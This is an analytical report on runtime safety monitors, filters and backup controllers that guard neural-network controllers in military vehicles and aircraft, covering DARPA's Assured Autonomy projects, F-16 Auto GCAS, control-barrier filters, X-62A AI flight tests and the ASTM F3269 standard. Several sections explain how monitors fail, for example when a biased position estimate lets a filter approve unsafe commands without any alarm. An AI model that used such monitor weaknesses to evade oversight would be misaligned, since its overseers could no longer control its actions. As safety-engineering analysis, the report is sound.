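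The safety proof still used the simple model. Kopylov and colleagues write that the safety net is "not yet applicable to the real vehicle". A monitor built from that model would probably have raised alarms constantly, because the real steering never responds instantly. This is hard to reconcile with DARPA's earlier summary, unless the monitor on the MRZR only recorded deviations or came from a different proof. Either way, the test isn't evidence that the published safety net can protect a real vehicle. HRL had time to make the safety net applicable to the real vehicle, since HigherGov's *FA875018C0092* lists the company's contract as running until September 2024.

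Even a matching model could be too strict. The team's first definition of a feasible waypoint rejected so many of the planner's waypoints that they had to relax it and redo the proof. They suspect the new definition is still too cautious, because a network trained in simulation rated some states as safe that the proof excludes, though nobody had yet proved those ratings correct.

### Learning where a quadcopter crashes

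Dynamic Object Language Labs, a Massachusetts company, ran the DARPA-funded ADAM DMS project from May 2019 to September 2021. In *Assured Autonomy Using Dynamic Monitors and Simulation (ADAM DMS)*, Robertson and Manghwani (2022) start from a problem they knew from flying real quadcopters. If a gust beside a building tips the aircraft too far, its built-in controller can't level it again, even from a great height, though a skilled human pilot often can.

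To find how much tilt the built-in controller could correct, the team had a simulated quadcopter climb to a set altitude, then tilted it suddenly. They varied roll and pitch from −40 to 40, presumably in degrees, in winds of 0 to 4 meters per second. If the quadcopter crashed, they marked the state as unsafe.

They also developed a clustering algorithm to group such points into regions. It divides a set of points only if doing so shortens the description of the whole set. For example, if crashes occur at roll angles spread over 80 degrees, recording one angle to the nearest degree takes about 6.3 bits (log₂ 80). If the crashes fall into two equal groups, each 10 degrees wide, recording an angle takes 3.3 bits within its group plus 1 bit to identify the group. Dividing the set saves 2 bits per point, so the algorithm divides it. The real algorithm uses bell curves instead of flat ranges and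 works in many dimensions. A second stage merges groups that the first should not have separated, which lets the algorithm follow curved boundaries.

The monitor is a small neural network. A quadcopter in flight doesn't measure its state directly, so the network takes six sensor readings, three of acceleration and three of rotation speed, and predicts whether the quadcopter will crash under its built-in controller. The team trained it on 50,000 of about a million recorded readings. On the rest, it was right 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the wind.

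The monitor did much better than guessing, but its error rate doesn't separate missed dangers from false alarms. In the data without wind, 57% of the readings came from crashes, and the monitor was wrong on 6.8% of all readings. If all the errors were of one kind, it either missed 12% of the dangerous readings or rejected 16% of the safe ones.

The accuracy may also be overstated. If the team changed the angles in one-degree steps, each windless run supplied about 27 readings. The team split the readings at random, so the network was probably tested on readings from the same falls it had trained on. Holding back whole runs for testing would have been stricter. The network also has no altitude reading, so it can't distinguish a tilt at 100 meters from the same tilt at 5 meters.

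### Recovering from upside down

When the monitor predicts a crash, a switch gives control to a second learned component, which sets the speeds of the four rotors directly and can run them in reverse. The team trained this component by reinforcement learning, starting each attempt just outside the safe region and counting it as a success if the quadcopter got back inside. Once the component had learned to recover from one state, the team moved on to a neighboring one.

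Reinforcement learning often uses a table that lists the best action for each state. Dividing the states finely makes the table enormous, while dividing them coarsely groups states that need different actions. ADAM DMS used its clusters as the entries, so the table became more detailed only where an action's outcome changed. Training still took weeks, and the first success came after several days of crashes.

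The final controller recovered from a tilt just beyond the built-in controller's limit with little loss of altitude. It also recovered from completely inverted flight, though the quadcopter fell a long way first. Near the ground, the quadcopter might not have room to turn upright, so Robertson and Manghwani describe an alternative in which it reverses its rotors, stabilizes upside down, climbs, and then rolls upright. They say the controller could recover from any orientation with enough altitude. They show individual recoveries but don't report a success rate or how much altitude was lost.

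All of this took place in simulation. The team had two simulators, a fast, crude one without wind and a slow, detailed one. They planned to start training on the first and refine the result on the second, but ran out of time. They had hoped this transfer would show how to move a controller from a simulator to a real aircraft. The learned controller would use data from normal flights to correct its model, for example if hovering took more thrust than expected. This could correct small differences between the simulator and the aircraft, but data from level flight contain little information about how a real quadcopter behaves upside down with its rotors reversed.

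Handing control back to the built-in controller is another difficulty. The controller gets no signal that the switch has been discarding its commands, and it may react violently when it regains control. Delays in passing sensor data also made the recoveries jerky.

### Guarding a learned system with learned parts

The safety proof for the Simplex architecture depends on the monitor and the backup controller. In ADAM DMS, both were learned from simulation, and neither was proved correct. They guarded conventional autopilot software, so the demonstration had unverified learned parts overruling a programmed controller, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Robertson and Manghwani also intended the method for learned systems but didn't test it on one.

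A false alarm wastes time or reduces performance if the backup controller is verified, but it can cause a crash if the backup is learned. For example, if a gust tips the quadcopter too far in 1,000 of a million flights, all 1,000 crash without a monitor. If the monitor detects 90% of these cases and the learned controller recovers from 90% of those, 190 crash. But if the monitor also raises a false alarm in one flight in a hundred, it hands about 10,000 healthy aircraft to the learned controller. If that controller crashes 1% of them, the total is about 290 crashes, still far fewer than without a monitor. If it crashes 10%, the total is about 1,190, which is worse than having no monitor.

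The best argument for the design is that an inverted quadcopter would otherwise certainly crash. Nobody had a verified controller that could right one, so even an unreliable controller could save some aircraft. This argument justifies using the learned controller only when the danger is clear, and a conventional rule based on measured tilt angle might identify those cases more reliably than the network. Robertson and Manghwani also suggest using the monitor without the recovery controller, as a warning sensor for designers.

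Formal verification of the monitor would be difficult because engineers would first have to specify which readings lead to a crash. The team had no formula for this, which is why they ran the simulations. Given such a formula, a tool like Marabou could probably search a small network with six inputs for errors.

Another option is to check a learned backup each time before relying on it. The *ISAACS poster* describes a safety controller trained against worst-case disturbances on a simulated car. The car had no safety violations when software forecast the backup's maneuver, allowing for those disturbances, and intervened whenever the forecast wasn't safe. Simpler checks occasionally failed. The guarantee comes from the forecast, so the learned controller only has to produce maneuvers that often pass the check. Making that forecast for a quadcopter would require an accurate model of inverted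 flight.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends deriving monitors from verified properties and switching to a verified controller. HRL followed that approach, but its proof covers a vehicle simpler than the MRZR. Kopylov and colleagues doubt that their manual methods can handle friction, delayed controls and rough terrain, so they plan to have neural networks suggest parts of the proof. If KeYmaera X checks the finished proof, a bad suggestion would waste the team's time but couldn't make the monitor approve an unsafe command.

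## Air Force: from F-16 ground-collision avoidance to neural-network control

The Air Force has had a runtime monitor in service since 2014, on fighters with human pilots, whereas neither the Army vehicle nor the quadcopter project put one into everyday use. The monitor, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and returns control to the pilot. Air Force researchers have since applied the same principle to neural networks that fly aircraft, and AI agents have flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, with a safety pilot aboard.

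### A monitor for human pilots

A distracted or unconscious pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed Auto GCAS to prevent them.

The system resembles the Simplex architecture, with the pilot as the untrusted controller and a fixed pull-up as the backup. NASA slides by Mark Skoog, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, and an account from the Air Force Reserve Command describe how it works:

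1. Sensors measure the aircraft's position, speed and attitude.
2. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its escape maneuver now.
3. It looks up the terrain ahead in a stored digital map and reduces it to a simple profile.
4. It compares the path with the profile, allowing for errors in both.
5. When the predicted path touches the profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
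6. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot takes over again.

An F-16 flying at 200 meters per second in a 30-degree dive over flat ground loses 100 meters of altitude every second. If rolling upright takes one second, the aircraft loses 100 meters before it starts to pull up. The pull-up follows a curve with a radius of about 1,020 meters, and the aircraft loses another 137 meters before it levels out. The system therefore has to act at 237 meters, plus a buffer for errors. Without the pull-up, the aircraft would hit the ground 2.4 seconds after passing 237 meters.

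The system waits this long on purpose. Skoog says it is meant to avoid collisions without impeding the pilot. Fighter pilots often dive and fly low deliberately, so a system that interrupted them at 500 meters would disrupt their missions, and they would probably switch it off. Pilots can override a pull-up, as Defence Blog notes, but the system needs no action from them, so it works even when they are unconscious.

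The Air Force fielded its automatic ground-collision avoidance system on Block 40 and 50 F-16s in 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. In the latest official count, from the undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The number may be higher by now.

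This is much stronger evidence than any of DARPA's demonstrations because the emergencies were real. But a count of saves leaves out pull-ups that came too late or weren't needed. The development tests provide some evidence about late pull-ups. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% would fail in similar conditions. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. If that is right, and these accidents cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, the system would prevent almost three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

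The technology is still spreading. AFRL transferred it to the F-35 in 2019. The Air Education and Training Command's May 2026 photo report, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, describes an expansion and upgrade of the F-16 version. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers.

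Auto GCAS guards against pilot error and neither contains nor monitors a learned component. Its record shows that a late, automatic takeover can work on a fighter, but monitoring a neural network would probably be a different task. Trained pilots rarely need rescuing, as the 12 saved in more than a decade suggest, whereas a badly trained network might push toward the same limit on every flight, so the monitor would have to be right thousands of times.

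### From pilots to untrusted software

In 2013, AFRL began a project with Barron Associates, the firm that had extended the Simplex approach, to develop runtime assurance for flight-critical software that had not been fully verified, from mission planners to the innermost control loop. *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes what the project learned and applies it to cheap autopilots for small aircraft.

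One lesson from the project was to allow several backup controllers, each covering a different part of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and attitudes an aircraft can fly. One backup might recover from a steep bank at high altitude, for example, and another might climb away from the ground. Earlier research had used only one backup, so the advanced controller could operate only where that backup could recover the aircraft. The Boeing 777's older control laws restrict its newer ones in the same way. With several backups, the untrusted software could operate anywhere that at least one of them worked. The design also needed a zone around each backup's region wide enough for the monitor to act before the next check.

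Hook and colleagues also argue that the untrusted controller shouldn't be a complete black box. They want evidence that it works in at least part of the envelope. The Simplex safety proof doesn't require such evidence, but a vehicle whose main controller constantly fails would spend its mission flying on the backup controller.

In a small aircraft, the backup may be the pilot. Hook and colleagues warn that designers must then ensure the pilot can recover from the state the aircraft is in when the autopilot fails, or provide another backup, such as a parachute. They add that the monitor, switch and backup must be certified to the level required for the whole system, which is level A if a failure could kill someone. Runtime assurance therefore reduces the cost of certification only if these parts are much simpler than the autopilot.

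Ground-collision avoidance also influenced the civil rules. According to Skoog's slides, NASA became involved in the 2017 ASTM standard for bounding autonomous aircraft through its work with the Federal Aviation Administration on Auto GCAS. Collins later used the standard for taxiing.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Auto GCAS replaces the pilot's command completely. For neural networks, AFRL has concentrated on the safety filter, which changes an unsafe command only as much as necessary. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the filter as an optimization problem that a computer solves in every control cycle:

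choose u to minimize ‖u_des − u‖²

subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the network's command, u is the command the filter sends, and x is the state of the aircraft. The function h is a safety margin that is positive inside the set of recoverable states and zero at the edge. ḣ is the margin's rate of change under u. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h.

The second line is the barrier condition. At the edge, α(h) is zero, so the condition allows only commands that don't reduce the margin. Farther inside, the margin may shrink, but the allowed rate falls as the aircraft nears the edge. If the aircraft starts inside the set and every command satisfies the condition, it can never leave. If the network's command already satisfies the condition, it is the closest safe command, so the filter sends it unchanged.

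A one-dimensional example with invented figures shows how this works. A wingman is approaching a lead aircraft from directly behind. The gap between them is d meters, the wingman is closing at v meters per second, and the gap must never fall below 50 meters. The command a is the change in closing speed, and the wingman can reduce that speed by at most 2 meters per second every second. It needs v²/4 meters to stop closing, so the margin is

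h = d − 50 − v²/4

The gap shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance changes at the rate va/2, so ḣ = −v − va/2. With α(h) = 0.2h, the barrier condition becomes

a ≤ 0.4h/v − 2

Suppose the wingman is closing at 10 meters per second, and the network commands it to speed up by 0.5 meters per second squared:

| Gap | Margin h | Highest a allowed | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 75 m | +1.0 m/s² | +0.5 m/s² |
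| 125 m | 50 m | 0 | 0 |
| 100 m | 25 m | −1.0 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |
| 75 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |

At 150 meters the filter does not change the command. At 125 meters it prevents the wingman from speeding up, and at 100 meters it commands gentle braking. At 75 meters the wingman needs all of the remaining 25 meters to stop closing, so the filter commands full braking.

Without the stopping distance in the margin, the filter would treat a wingman 51 meters away as safe at any closing speed.

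The mathematics assumes that commands change continuously, but a real computer updates them several times a second, so engineers need to add a small buffer. Changes in the lead aircraft's speed can also make the calculation wrong. If the lead slows by 1 meter per second every second, the wingman's full braking reduces the closing speed only half as fast. A wingman 75 meters away would then need 50 meters instead of 25 to stop closing, and would come within 25 meters of the lead.

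A second limit can make the problem impossible to solve. If the wingman has to turn left to avoid the lead and right to stay inside a geofence, there may be no command that does both. Skoog's slides describe a NASA system for small unmanned aircraft that handles such conflicts by ranking the consequences. Hitting another aircraft could kill someone, while hitting the ground would probably destroy only property, so avoiding the other aircraft takes priority. NASA began flight tests in May 2017. In one scenario with a planned route, a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle, the software switched control among separate functions for following the route, staying out of the zone and avoiding the ground.

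### Switching compared with filtering

A switch is easier to build than a filter, but it is also easy to get wrong. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that a popular design doesn't guarantee safety. This design predicts where the untrusted controller will take the vehicle over the next few seconds and switches if the path becomes unsafe.

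Suppose the wingman's monitor runs once a second and predicts the gap one second ahead. At a gap of 61 meters, closing at 10 meters per second, it predicts 51 meters and allows the command. One second later, at 51 meters, it predicts 41 meters and switches to full braking. But the wingman needs 25 meters to stop closing, so the gap shrinks to 26 meters. Auto GCAS avoids this mistake because it predicts the path of the escape maneuver rather than the current flight path.

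Switching at the edge of the recoverable states is safe, but Miller and colleagues show that it can rule out safe uses of the untrusted controller. They therefore train the switching rule by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for using the untrusted controller. They adjust the rewards so that if the best rule's total reward isn't negative, that rule is guaranteed to be safe in the modeled system. In most of their aircraft scenarios, the trained rule used the untrusted controller significantly more than existing switching designs did.

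Miller and colleagues classify filtering as safe too, but they note that a filter only keeps each command close to the original. It doesn't optimize for other goals, such as saving fuel. Their experiments compare two kinds of switch, so they don't measure the difference between a switch and a filter.

The wingman example gives an idea of that difference. Suppose the network keeps commanding a steady closing speed of 10 meters per second, starting from a gap of 150 meters:

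| | Switch | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at first intervention | 75 m | 125 m |
| Hardest braking | 2 m/s² | about 1 m/s² |
| Gap after 12.5 seconds | 50 m | 58 m |
| Closing speed after 12.5 seconds | 0 | about 2 m/s |
| Time spent overriding the network so far | 5 s | 10 s |

The filter brakes half as hard, which is better for the pilot and airframe, but it starts much earlier and overrides the network for twice as long. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of filter "minimally invasive", which describes the size of each change but not how often the filter intervenes. A steeper α would delay the intervention. With α(h) = h instead of 0.2h, the filter would allow the network's command until the gap was 85 meters, but would then have to brake more sharply.

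The filter also avoids the jerking between two controllers that a switch can cause. It therefore looks like the better choice for formation flight, where the wingman has to stay near the limit for a long time. Auto GCAS doesn't have to keep the aircraft near the limit, since an F-16 that has just missed the ground should be climbing away from it.

### What a formation-flight monitor must enforce

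The filter can enforce only the limits that engineers give it. Hobbs and colleagues derived those limits for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would steer a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, while a filter prevented collisions and kept the wingman inside the test range. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with a safety pilot aboard.

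The analysts used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts from unacceptable losses, such as a death, a destroyed aircraft or a failed mission, and works back to the hazards that could cause them. They then diagram every signal that passes between the people, computers and aircraft. For each signal, they ask whether harm could follow if it is wrong, missing, too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. They write a requirement for each harmful case. The method can reveal accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact unsafely.

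For the filter's output, the main requirements are:

- It must correct any command that would bring the wingman too close to another aircraft or take it out of the approved airspace.
- Its corrections must stay within the aircraft's structural limits, its flight envelope and what the pilot's body can stand.
- It must intervene only when necessary.
- If it fails or can't find a safe command, it must send an error signal that automatically gives control to the safety pilot.

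The last requirement covers conflicts between two limits. The other requirements also conflict with each other to some extent, because a filter with a large safety buffer will intervene more often than necessary. Hobbs and colleagues leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to be set at the design stage.

The analysis also revealed a missing check. A test engineer could switch on the network when the wingman was already too close to the lead or the edge of the range for any filter to help. The Simplex proof assumes a recoverable starting state, so Hobbs and colleagues decided that the system should check for one and warn the pilot before the settings reach the filter.

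Old data can also cause trouble. If the lead is flying at 150 meters per second and its position report arrives half a second late, the report places the lead 75 meters behind its true position. A wingman following it would brake unnecessarily. A wingman that had overshot the lead would overestimate the gap by 75 meters and might drop back too close, and one flying alongside could misjudge which way to turn. The requirements include tolerating small delays and taking all the values in a report from the same moment.

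The filter doesn't enforce every rule. For example, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second (about 3 meters per second) when it is between 100 and 300 feet from the lead, but the filter in the example would allow 10 meters per second at 75 meters (about 246 feet). Hobbs and colleagues treat this rule as a soft constraint, which the network learns to follow in training but nothing enforces. The safety pilot has to watch for violations and, under the requirements, must know that the filter doesn't.

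The plan therefore relies on a person for everything the software doesn't cover. It limits flights to daylight and good weather, with no adversary, and depends on the crews to notice any condition outside those assumptions. But the analysis also lists a distracted, overloaded or unconscious pilot as a possible cause of accidents, and these are the failures Auto GCAS exists to correct.

### AI agents on the X-62A

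The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16D that the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base uses for research. A computer can make it handle like other aircraft or give control to experimental software. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft's simulation system protects the airframe from that software by confining experiments to a part of the F-16's flight envelope and monitoring quantities such as airspeed, angle of attack, roll and wing load. If one exceeds its limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller. The aircraft then handles like an ordinary F-16, and the safety pilot flies it. The pilot can also take control at any time.

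This is a switch with a human backup. The smaller envelope leaves the pilot room to recover, but its limits protect the aircraft only from overstress and loss of control, not from collisions. In the Have Leash design, the filter and the safety pilot have to prevent those. In an earlier test on the same aircraft, Have Raider in 2015, an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft only recorded when it would have acted. That test used a conventional controller, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions.

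AI agents came later, in 12 test flights in December 2022 and 21 in 2023, according to Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*, a Vietnamese news report. The 2023 flights included the first within-visual-range dogfights between the X-62A and a crewed F-16, as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program. The aircraft came within about 600 meters of each other at a combined speed of about 1,900 kilometers per hour. If they had been flying straight at each other, they would have met in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could hardly notice a bad command, take over and turn away in that time, so would have had to act earlier.

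The most recent tests, a campaign called HAVE HEAT, took place in April 2026. An AI agent flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. The agent used live data from an infrared sensor pod, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) mentions training the agents, so they presumably contain learned components. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* says a human safety pilot is aboard every test flight.

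Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful, but neither its announcement nor the report in Military & Aerospace Electronics gives the number attempted, how often the safety pilot took over, or whether the aircraft's limits ever disconnected the agent. The 27 intercepts therefore show that the agent can do the task, but not how much of the safety came from the agent and how much from the pilot. Even if nobody intervened in any of the 27, the true intervention rate could be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence.

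A parallel campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, came closer to testing a monitor. It included "enhanced safety rules to prevent autonomous vehicles from violating user-established operational limits", according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). The announcement doesn't specify whether these rules switch controllers, filter commands or only warn, and it gives no results. The team also put an outside supplier's AI agent on the aircraft. Such rules are more important for an agent like this because the Air Force may know little about how it works.

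The X-62A remains a research aircraft in 2026. The next phase of its upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and modern data links. The Test Pilot School expects the finished aircraft to support the Air Force's highest-priority programs. The work may eventually help uncrewed combat aircraft, which can't carry a safety pilot.

### If the position estimate is wrong

Auto GCAS, the filter and the X-62A's limits all depend on accurate measurements. One fair objection is that perception is the hardest problem with learned components, and that a monitor relying on the same perception can't catch its errors.

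In the wingman example, if the sensor overstates the gap by 20 meters, the filter will let the wingman close to 30 meters while the sensor reports 50. No alarm goes off, because the computer uses the reported gap to check the barrier condition and finds that it holds at every step. The proof is still correct, but its guarantee depends on an accurate measurement of the gap.

An error is easy to handle if its maximum size is known. If engineers can show that the estimated gap is never wrong by more than 20 meters, they can set the minimum at 70 meters instead of 50, and the wingman will stay at least 50 meters away. Miller and colleagues describe a similar method for switches, in which the monitor calculates every state the vehicle could reach from any possible starting position. The drawback is a larger buffer and more interventions.

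GPS and inertial sensors usually have errors that engineers can estimate in this way. AFRL says Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. In formation flight, the lead aircraft reports its own position. These systems therefore avoid much of the perception problem, but they can still fail. A terrain database may lack a new radio mast, and an enemy can jam GPS. The formation-flight analysis lists the loss of GPS and other sensors among the causes of accidents, and requires both aircraft to check whether reported values are reasonable. Such a check would catch a sudden 500-meter jump in the reported gap between the aircraft, but probably not a constant 20-meter error.

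The objection is weaker when only the network's perception is wrong. If a network misread an infrared image and steered the X-62A toward the T-38, a filter that gets the T-38's position from a data link would still stop the X-62A from coming too close. The taxiing monitor likewise measures the aircraft's position separately from the camera network.

However, an enemy aircraft won't report its position. The infrared pod finds targets by their heat without revealing the position of the aircraft carrying it. But infrared sensors generally measure direction much better than distance, and the filter needs the distance. If the agent and the filter both use the pod's estimate, a single error can cause mistakes in both. The planned radar could provide a second measurement of distance, but using it would reveal the aircraft carrying it.

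For now, the safety pilot can check the sensors by looking out of the cockpit. The Have Leash rules depend on this, so they call for the wingman to stay level with or below the lead when the two aircraft are close, which lets the pilot keep the lead in sight.

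## What reached military use after the program

DARPA doesn't operate military vehicles, so a monitor from Assured Autonomy could enter military use only if an armed service or one of its suppliers adopted it. DARPA's 2019 budget request, HRL's contract record and the program's website mention no military vehicle in service that uses a monitor from the program, though classified use is possible. The program's influence is easier to trace in later DARPA research. Collins and a supplier of military autonomy software follow the same civil aviation standard, but that connection predates the program.

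### Publishing the tools

DARPA planned to spread the program's results mainly by releasing them for free. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *Continual Assurance of Learning-Enabled, Cyber-Physical Systems (LE-CPS)*, the program would produce publicly available tools that commercial and defense engineers could add to their design software.

*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, an undated summary of the program, lists two places for releasing them. One was CPS-VO, a website where researchers on cyber-physical systems share their work. The other was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's office for bringing AI into military use, but that release was only planned. The Pentagon merged the center into a larger office in 2022, so if the release hadn't happened by then, it would have needed a new host.

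The summary also lists workshops, publications and a competition for neural network verification tools as achievements of the program. These are good signs that the program influenced researchers, but they don't measure military use.

Even after a successful release, a military user would have had most of the work left to do. Vanderbilt's detector for unfamiliar images, for example, is a method rather than a finished monitor. To use it on a new reconnaissance drone, an engineer would have to retrain and recalibrate it on the drone's own images, find a new alarm threshold, and supply a backup maneuver that works whenever the alarm goes off. The engineer would have to repeat much of this for a new camera or a different kind of mission. HRL's proof method also takes a lot of work, since the waypoint proof took months and covered only a simplified vehicle.

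In *Assured Learning*, the software company Galois describes its plan to write monitors in Copilot, a language it had already created with NASA. An engineer writes a condition in Copilot, such as a limit on how long a heading error may last, and Copilot generates a program that checks it during operation. If an assumption made at design time failed, Galois's system would reassess the level of assurance and then either inform the user or change the vehicle's behavior. The company describes these as aims and names no vehicle that uses the result. Copilot predates the DARPA work, so its use elsewhere wouldn't show that the work had spread.

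Collins provides better evidence that some methods lasted past the program's scheduled end. In May 2023, Cofer presented a "toolbox" for trustworthy machine learning that included a runtime assurance architecture, monitors for out-of-distribution inputs, and verification tools such as Marabou, which had found the errors in Boeing's collision avoidance network. But Collins was one of the program's contractors, so the toolbox isn't evidence that anyone outside the program had adopted the monitors.

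### What the budget and contracts record

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for Assured Autonomy in fiscal year 2018, $17.5 million in 2019 and a request for $25.6 million in 2020, or about $59 million over three years. For 2020, DARPA planned to build monitors that detect when operating conditions differ from the training data. It also planned to try the program's technology on several vehicles of interest to the Defense Department. The entry doesn't name a service that had agreed to adopt the results.

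In the same document, DARPA's plans for two cybersecurity programs with similar budgets mention "transition partners", the organizations expected to take over a technology. One program was developing tools to find intruders in large networks, and the other software to disable botnets. The contrast suggests that Assured Autonomy was further from practical use, but the evidence is weak. DARPA wrote the document in March 2019, less than a year after work on Assured Autonomy began, and could have found a partner later.

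The Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center came closest to being a military user of the program's software. It supplied the MRZR vehicle and commented on how HRL's network drove, but lending a vehicle for research doesn't commit the Army to buying the software.

In May 2022, the Pentagon's operational test office published a page about the program. The page still described use in commercial and defense design products as expected, and it listed no adoption.

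HRL's contract continued beyond that date. According to HigherGov's *FA875018C0092 Definitive Contract*, the original agreement was worth $9.96 million and ran from May 2018 to May 2022. DARPA later extended it to September 2024 and raised its maximum value to $12.6 million. The Air Force Research Laboratory administered the contract for DARPA, which does not make it a user of HRL's monitor.

The extension was too small to fund the start of a military product. The government committed $11.1 million in total, about $1.1 million more than the original award. If HRL had spent the original award by May 2022, the extra 29 months cost about $470,000 a year, compared with $2.5 million a year before. That might pay a few researchers to adapt the safety proof to the MRZR's real steering, but it would hardly pay for preparing a vehicle for service. HigherGov doesn't list a purpose for the extension,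 which may simply have allowed HRL to finish delayed work.

ADAM DMS, the quadcopter project, left even less for a service to adopt, since it never got beyond simulation.

### When the backup takes over too often

DARPA based its next program partly on a criticism of runtime monitors. In *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a call for research proposals, the agency credits Assured Autonomy with producing verification tools, monitors with recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. It then points out that engineers who find a defect in a neural network can still do little except retrain it, which may not remove the defect. A monitor keeps the vehicle safe in the meantime, but if the network fails often, the backup controller keeps interrupting the mission.

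Suppose a reconnaissance drone's network encounters a situation it can't handle once every 20 minutes on average. Each time, the monitor correctly raises an alarm and the backup controller abandons the task. If these failures occur at random, the drone will complete only about 5% of its one-hour missions. A more accurate monitor wouldn't help, because every alarm was justified. If the network failed one tenth as often, the drone would complete about 74% of them.

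ANSR tries to produce that better network by combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules, equations or small programs. DARPA offers one possible training procedure:

1. Update the neural network to fit the training data, as usual.
2. Search for a combination of known rules, equations or small programs that reproduces the same data.
3. Combine the network with the result of that search, measure how well they fit the data together, and repeat until the symbolic part stops changing.

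Engineers could then inspect the symbolic part and check it against a specification, which they can't do for a large table of learned numbers. DARPA cites an earlier experiment in which a system learned its behavior as a small program and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. A readable program may still be wrong, and a neural network would probably still have to interpret the camera images, so the system would still need a monitor.

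The planned demonstration was much closer to combat than aircraft taxiing. An autonomous system would build a picture of activity in a dense, changing city without outside help. It would also carry a payload for "effects", a military term that can include weapons as well as jammers, and a human supervisor would control the payload's use. DARPA wanted strong guarantees that the system would avoid collisions and complete its mission.

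DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the selected teams. Collins had already described its ANSR project that May, and Cofer's slides list runtime monitoring, contracts between components and dynamic assurance cases among its methods. The connection to Assured Autonomy is therefore well documented, both in DARPA's call and in the methods Collins kept using, but the call and the slides describe only plans. To show that ANSR had solved the problem, the teams would have to report how often the backup controller still interrupts a mission.

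### Changing the controller instead of replacing it

A second DARPA program, Learning Introspective Control (LINC), has a weaker connection to Assured Autonomy. DARPA opened LINC to proposals in August 2021, while Assured Autonomy was still running, and the program overview in DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021) doesn't mention the earlier program. But LINC's onboard software continually compares the vehicle's measured behavior with a model, as HRL's monitor does, and looks for differences that could make the vehicle unstable.

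HRL's approach depends on a model that engineers fix and prove safe in advance. LINC's software learns its model from the vehicle and updates it after damage or a modification, such as a punctured tire or a heavy antenna on the roof. It then changes the control software and recalculates the vehicle's operating limits.

When the truck brakes on a wet road, a monitor like HRL's would only raise an alarm. LINC's software could learn how weakly the truck now brakes and start braking 12.5 meters before a line instead of 10, so the truck could continue its mission safely.

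The new model may be wrong. DARPA warns that a faulty sensor can cause an older type of adaptive controller to make changes that damage the vehicle. Suppose a speed sensor on the truck makes braking at 5 meters per second squared look like braking at 6. The software would learn a stopping distance of 8.3 meters, and the truck would stop 1.7 meters past the line. LINC is meant to compare data from several sensors to avoid such mistakes. That makes the adaptation safer, but it doesn't replace the proof HRL had for its fixed model.

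DARPA planned to test the first versions on a small Army robot. The robot would cross sand, dirt, gravel and tarmac on a course of about 10 by 20 meters, with slopes up to 30% and sideways tilts up to 35 degrees. DARPA would reveal the details only shortly before each exercise, so that teams couldn't tune their software to the course. This is a better test of unfamiliar conditions than one in which the developers choose the faults. This plan doesn't show whether the software passed.

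### What ASTM F3269 requires

The ASTM standard that Collins used for taxiing gives manufacturers a way to put an untrusted function on an aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the second edition while ASTM's members were still voting on it, so the text published in 2021 may differ in places. The standard calls the untrusted part the "complex function", and Cofer put the learned component in that role. Four trusted parts surround it:

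| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the other trusted parts use them |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehavior and selects a response |
| Switch | Passes on either the complex function's output or a backup's |
| Recovery function (the backup controller) | Keeps the vehicle in a safe state |

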